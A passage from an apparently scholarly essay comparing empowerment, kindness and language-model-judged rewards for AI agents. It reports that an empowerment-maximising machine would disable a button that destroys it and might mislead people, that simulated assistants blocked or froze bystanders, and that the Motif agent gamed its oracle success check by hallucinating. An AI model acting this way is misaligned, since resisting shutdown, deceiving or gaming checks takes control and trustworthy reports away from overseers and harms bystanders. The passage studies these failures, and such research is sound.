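where each C is her chance of reaching one of the possible goals. If she can pick either of two outcomes for certain, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can pick either of two coin tosses, each between two new outcomes, she has a chance of ½ at four goals, and her power is log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more.

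Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power depends on how well she is likely to choose, so more options don't always increase it. They model a person who usually picks the action she wants but makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. At one level of reliability (β = 2 in their model), two options give her 0.63 bits of power, six give her 1.09 and twenty give her only 0.65. A machine that maximises her power would therefore offer about six options, while one that maximises the usual empowerment would offer as many as it could.

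Mistakes also give the machine a reason to check before it obeys. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the later version of the theory, works out a case in which a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and success is discounted by 1% for each step of delay. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once and 0.964 if it asks her to confirm. A second request would lower it to 0.958. The machine should therefore ask once and then obey, since refusing would put her goal out of reach. It also has a reason to promise in advance how it will respond to each command, because she can then use it to reach more goals.

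In the only experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. The robot had no information about where she wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows that the calculation works in a very small world with one person.

Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The machine would usually let people pause it, unless they depended on it heavily, but it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if the false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham admit both, but doubt that such behaviour is undesirable when it increases human power as they measure it. That defence assumes their measure is right, but people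 would most need the button if it were wrong. They reduce the risk by having the machine favour actions that increase human power without always choosing the one that scores highest, since the formula will probably miss something.

### When helping one person limits another

Most assistants work near people they aren't helping. Suppose a robot is helping Ann in a warehouse where Bill also works. Ann and Bill can each reach four bays, and a heavy rack stands in the aisle between them. If the robot moves the rack towards Bill, Ann can reach four more bays, but two of Bill's are blocked. If it also unlocks a side door, Ann can reach sixteen bays and Bill still only two.

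Heitzig and Potham combine people's power into a total that gives more weight to those with the least. With the inequality setting they chose in 2025, and when every option is certain, the total is found by calculating 1/(number of options) for each person, adding these up, and taking minus the logarithm of the sum.

| Robot's choice | Ann's options | Bill's options | Ann's bits | Both people's bits | Heitzig and Potham's total |
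|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rack | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Move the rack | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Move it and unlock the door | 16 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.83 |

The robot moves the rack and unlocks the door if it works only for Ann or if it maximises the sum of Ann's and Bill's bits. With the third total, it leaves the rack alone. No number of extra bays for Ann would change that, because after the move Bill's two options alone would contribute ½ to the sum, as much as both people contributed before the move.

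That protection weakens in a larger group. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham pointed out that with this setting, taking away someone's last choice between two options can't be offset by any gain to one other person who also had two, but it can be offset by gains to two such people. If each of them goes from two options to five, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4, which the machine scores as an improvement, although the third person now has no choice. According to their 2026 paper, protecting one person's last choice against gains to k others requires an inequality setting of at least log₂ (k + 1), which for eight billion people is about 33 instead of 1.

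Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used simulations to test how often the problem arises. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant on random 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less control than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

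| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Serves user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go to that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so the figures include failures to help as well as harm.

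The comparison partly supports empowerment, because goal inference did worse once the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if everyone nearby moved at random. If they are right, the empowerment assistant's lower figure depends on a crude estimate, and with a better model of the bystander it might learn to freeze her too.

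They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the reward the user collected. Some of that loss is unavoidable when two people need the same space, and someone has to decide how much each person's control should count.

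Counting options fairly could still leave Bill badly off. The two bays he loses might contain the toilets and the first-aid kit, while the bays Ann gains hold only packing tape. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every goal equal weight. Heitzig and Potham took their idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. They avoided listing the abilities that matter most because such lists are hard to compile, but Bill's case is a reason to have one.

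### Options and what people do with them

Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI that empowered people would serve most of their long-term values without anyone having to list them. He asks readers what they would like to become in a thousand or a million years, and expects that nearly all of them, whatever they value today, would want the options that come with health, wealth and power. He also thinks evolution gave people curiosity, ambition and even a sense of fun largely because these lead to empowerment, with sexual attraction as an exception.

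Critics replied that an AI working only for someone's empowerment would never approve of spending $100 on a good meal, since saving the money would give the person more options later. Cannell agreed, and said this was why the title includes "almost". He thought empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and that the short-term part should be much easier to model. But the two are hard to separate. For example, a mother who sits up with her feverish son doesn't do it for short-term pleasure, and her reason has little to do with her future options.

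Another critic imagined an AI that spends a day brainwashing someone to want more power, so that she acquires far more of it afterwards. Cannell answered that a very capable AI could create wealth for her more easily than it could turn her into someone who creates it. That may be true, but a maximiser could do both. The same critic also doubted the evolutionary explanation, arguing that if people wanted status only because it is useful for almost any purpose, they should all want it to a similar degree, but some care about it much more than others, apparently partly because of their genes.

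Having a child reduces a couple's options, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants an assistant that discourages it for that reason. Heitzig and Potham's theory partly addresses this because it counts having a child as a goal. Preventing it would put that goal out of reach, so the machine should ask the couple to confirm and then help. But the parents' reduced options after the birth lower the machine's total reward for years, so a machine that gives the future enough weight has a reason to delay.

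The gambler who wants to stop is a harder case for effective empowerment. He might ask an assistant to block every betting site, which would remove options he uses daily. Heitzig and Potham's machine might help him, because he will have less power once his savings are gone. Helping him would be right, but the same reasoning would count against the mother's nights with her son if they made her miss a promotion. In both cases, the machine would be protecting the person's future options, although what matters is how that person wants to live.

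### Kindness as a reward

A machine could be rewarded for giving people what they want rather than for giving them options, which may be a poor substitute. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes this as an intrinsic motivation for language models. He worries that developers will train a model to please people while also giving it curiosity or a drive for control, and that it will learn to look selfless while it pursues power. He would add kindness, which he defines as the motivation to maximise another person's reward.

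The other person's reward is unknown, so Hewson uses the model's own reward as an estimate. The model replies to a message, predicts the other person's answer, and then swaps the names so that the conversation reads from that person's side. It scores the predicted answer as if it were its own and learns to write replies that lead to high scores.

Hewson acknowledges that people often don't want what the machine is rewarded for. A model with a strong reward for surprise would treat surprising a tired mother as the kindest way to help her. He also notes that the method considers only the person in the conversation, who might ask for help in hurting someone else. He reports no experiments and leaves the central task, inferring what other people want from their behavior, to future work. Human empowerment was attractive because it seemed to avoid that task.

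If "reward" means whatever reinforces behaviour, even a perfect estimate of the gambler's reward would wrongly imply that kindness means letting him win. Hewson argues that people's rewards already include their desires for autonomy and freedom. That helps only if those desires outweigh the pull of the slot machine, and in the gambler they don't.

### Letting a language model judge

Researchers have also tried to fix a flaw in curiosity rewards. An agent rewarded for learning progress in a large world can always find another trivial thing to learn, such as collecting six pieces of wood after it has learned to collect five. In OMNI (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues reasoned that language models have learned from people's writing what people find interesting. They had a language model pick tasks that were interesting given what the agent could already do, and trained the agent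 on those it could currently learn. These agents learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) turned such judgements into a reward for playing *NetHack*, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon and fights monsters. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, for example when the player kills a monster or bumps into a wall. The researchers showed pairs of messages from earlier games to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked it which message was better. It could decline to choose.

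A smaller network then learned a score r for each message that reproduced these preferences:

probability of preferring message 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Under the formula, a message that scores 1 higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. During play, the agent's reward for a message was the message's score divided by a power of the number of times the agent had already seen it in the game. If the score was below a threshold, the agent received nothing. The division is a form of novelty reward, and it kept the agent from repeating one high-scoring event forever.

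An agent trained only on this reward ended with a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score hurried downwards, where points are plentiful and the monsters are dangerous. The other fought more monsters, gained experience and lived longer, which is closer to how people play. Random network distillation, which rewards only novelty, didn't have this effect. It never succeeded in tasks that required the agent to reach the third or fourth level of the dungeon, while Motif made substantial progress on them. It did reach a better final result than Motif in the easiest task, finding the second level.

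Motif's agent benefited from a good deal of information about *NetHack* already in Llama 2, which the other agents lacked. The messages also came from agents that had trained on the game score, so they covered events a beginner would seldom see. The result is good evidence that human knowledge can guide exploration, but not that an agent could discover the same priorities for itself.

### Two harmless rewards that misled together

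The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. When Klissarov and colleagues combined Motif's reward with a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without copying human players.

But the agent had found a way to get the reward without reaching the oracle. It killed a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, ate it, and then stayed close to another monster. A hallucinating player sees monsters change their appearance at random, and eventually this one looked like the oracle. The success check used only what appeared beside the agent, so it gave the reward. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the agent reached the real oracle.

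Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Motif's reward alone produced sensible play because it gave the agent no reason to make something else look like the oracle. The task reward alone was too rare to teach the agent much. Together, the two rewards taught the agent to survive until it met the right monster and gave it a reason to eat that monster. A designer who tested each reward separately would have missed the problem, so adding a second reward for people's welfare or freedom may not make curiosity safe.

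Human writing is also an uncertain guide to what people value. People often write about murders, wars and disasters because they find them interesting, but they would be horrified by a machine that produced more of them. A designer can instruct the language model to prefer something else, and Klissarov and colleagues found that changing the instructions changed the agent's style of play. The agent then pursues what the designer described, and the reward becomes a way of describing a task in words.

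### What remains intrinsic

Some of these rewards come closer than others to Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, in which the meaning of the information doesn't matter. The reward used by Myers and colleagues still compares probabilities, and its formula is the same whether the worker is heading for the canteen or a cupboard. But it measures someone else's control, so the designer has to specify who counts as a person, which actions are that person's and how far ahead to look. Heitzig and Potham's reward also requires a list of possible goals, a model of human error and a rule for dividing power fairly. They also describe a version that learns which goals people are likely to have. The more it learned, the more it would resemble an assistant that infers what its user wants.

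Motif's reward doesn't fit the definition of intrinsic motivation because it depends on what the messages mean. It resembles older intrinsic rewards only in dividing the reward for a message by how often the agent has seen it. OMNI keeps more of the older approach because it still requires that the agent can learn a task, but it uses a model trained on human opinion to choose among the learnable tasks.

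Hewson uses "intrinsic" differently. He calls kindness intrinsic because the machine would pursue another person's reward as an end, even if that had little to do with its own learning. By that standard, giving the warehouse robot a reward of 10 for every parcel would also be intrinsic, as long as nobody meant the parcels to lead to anything else.
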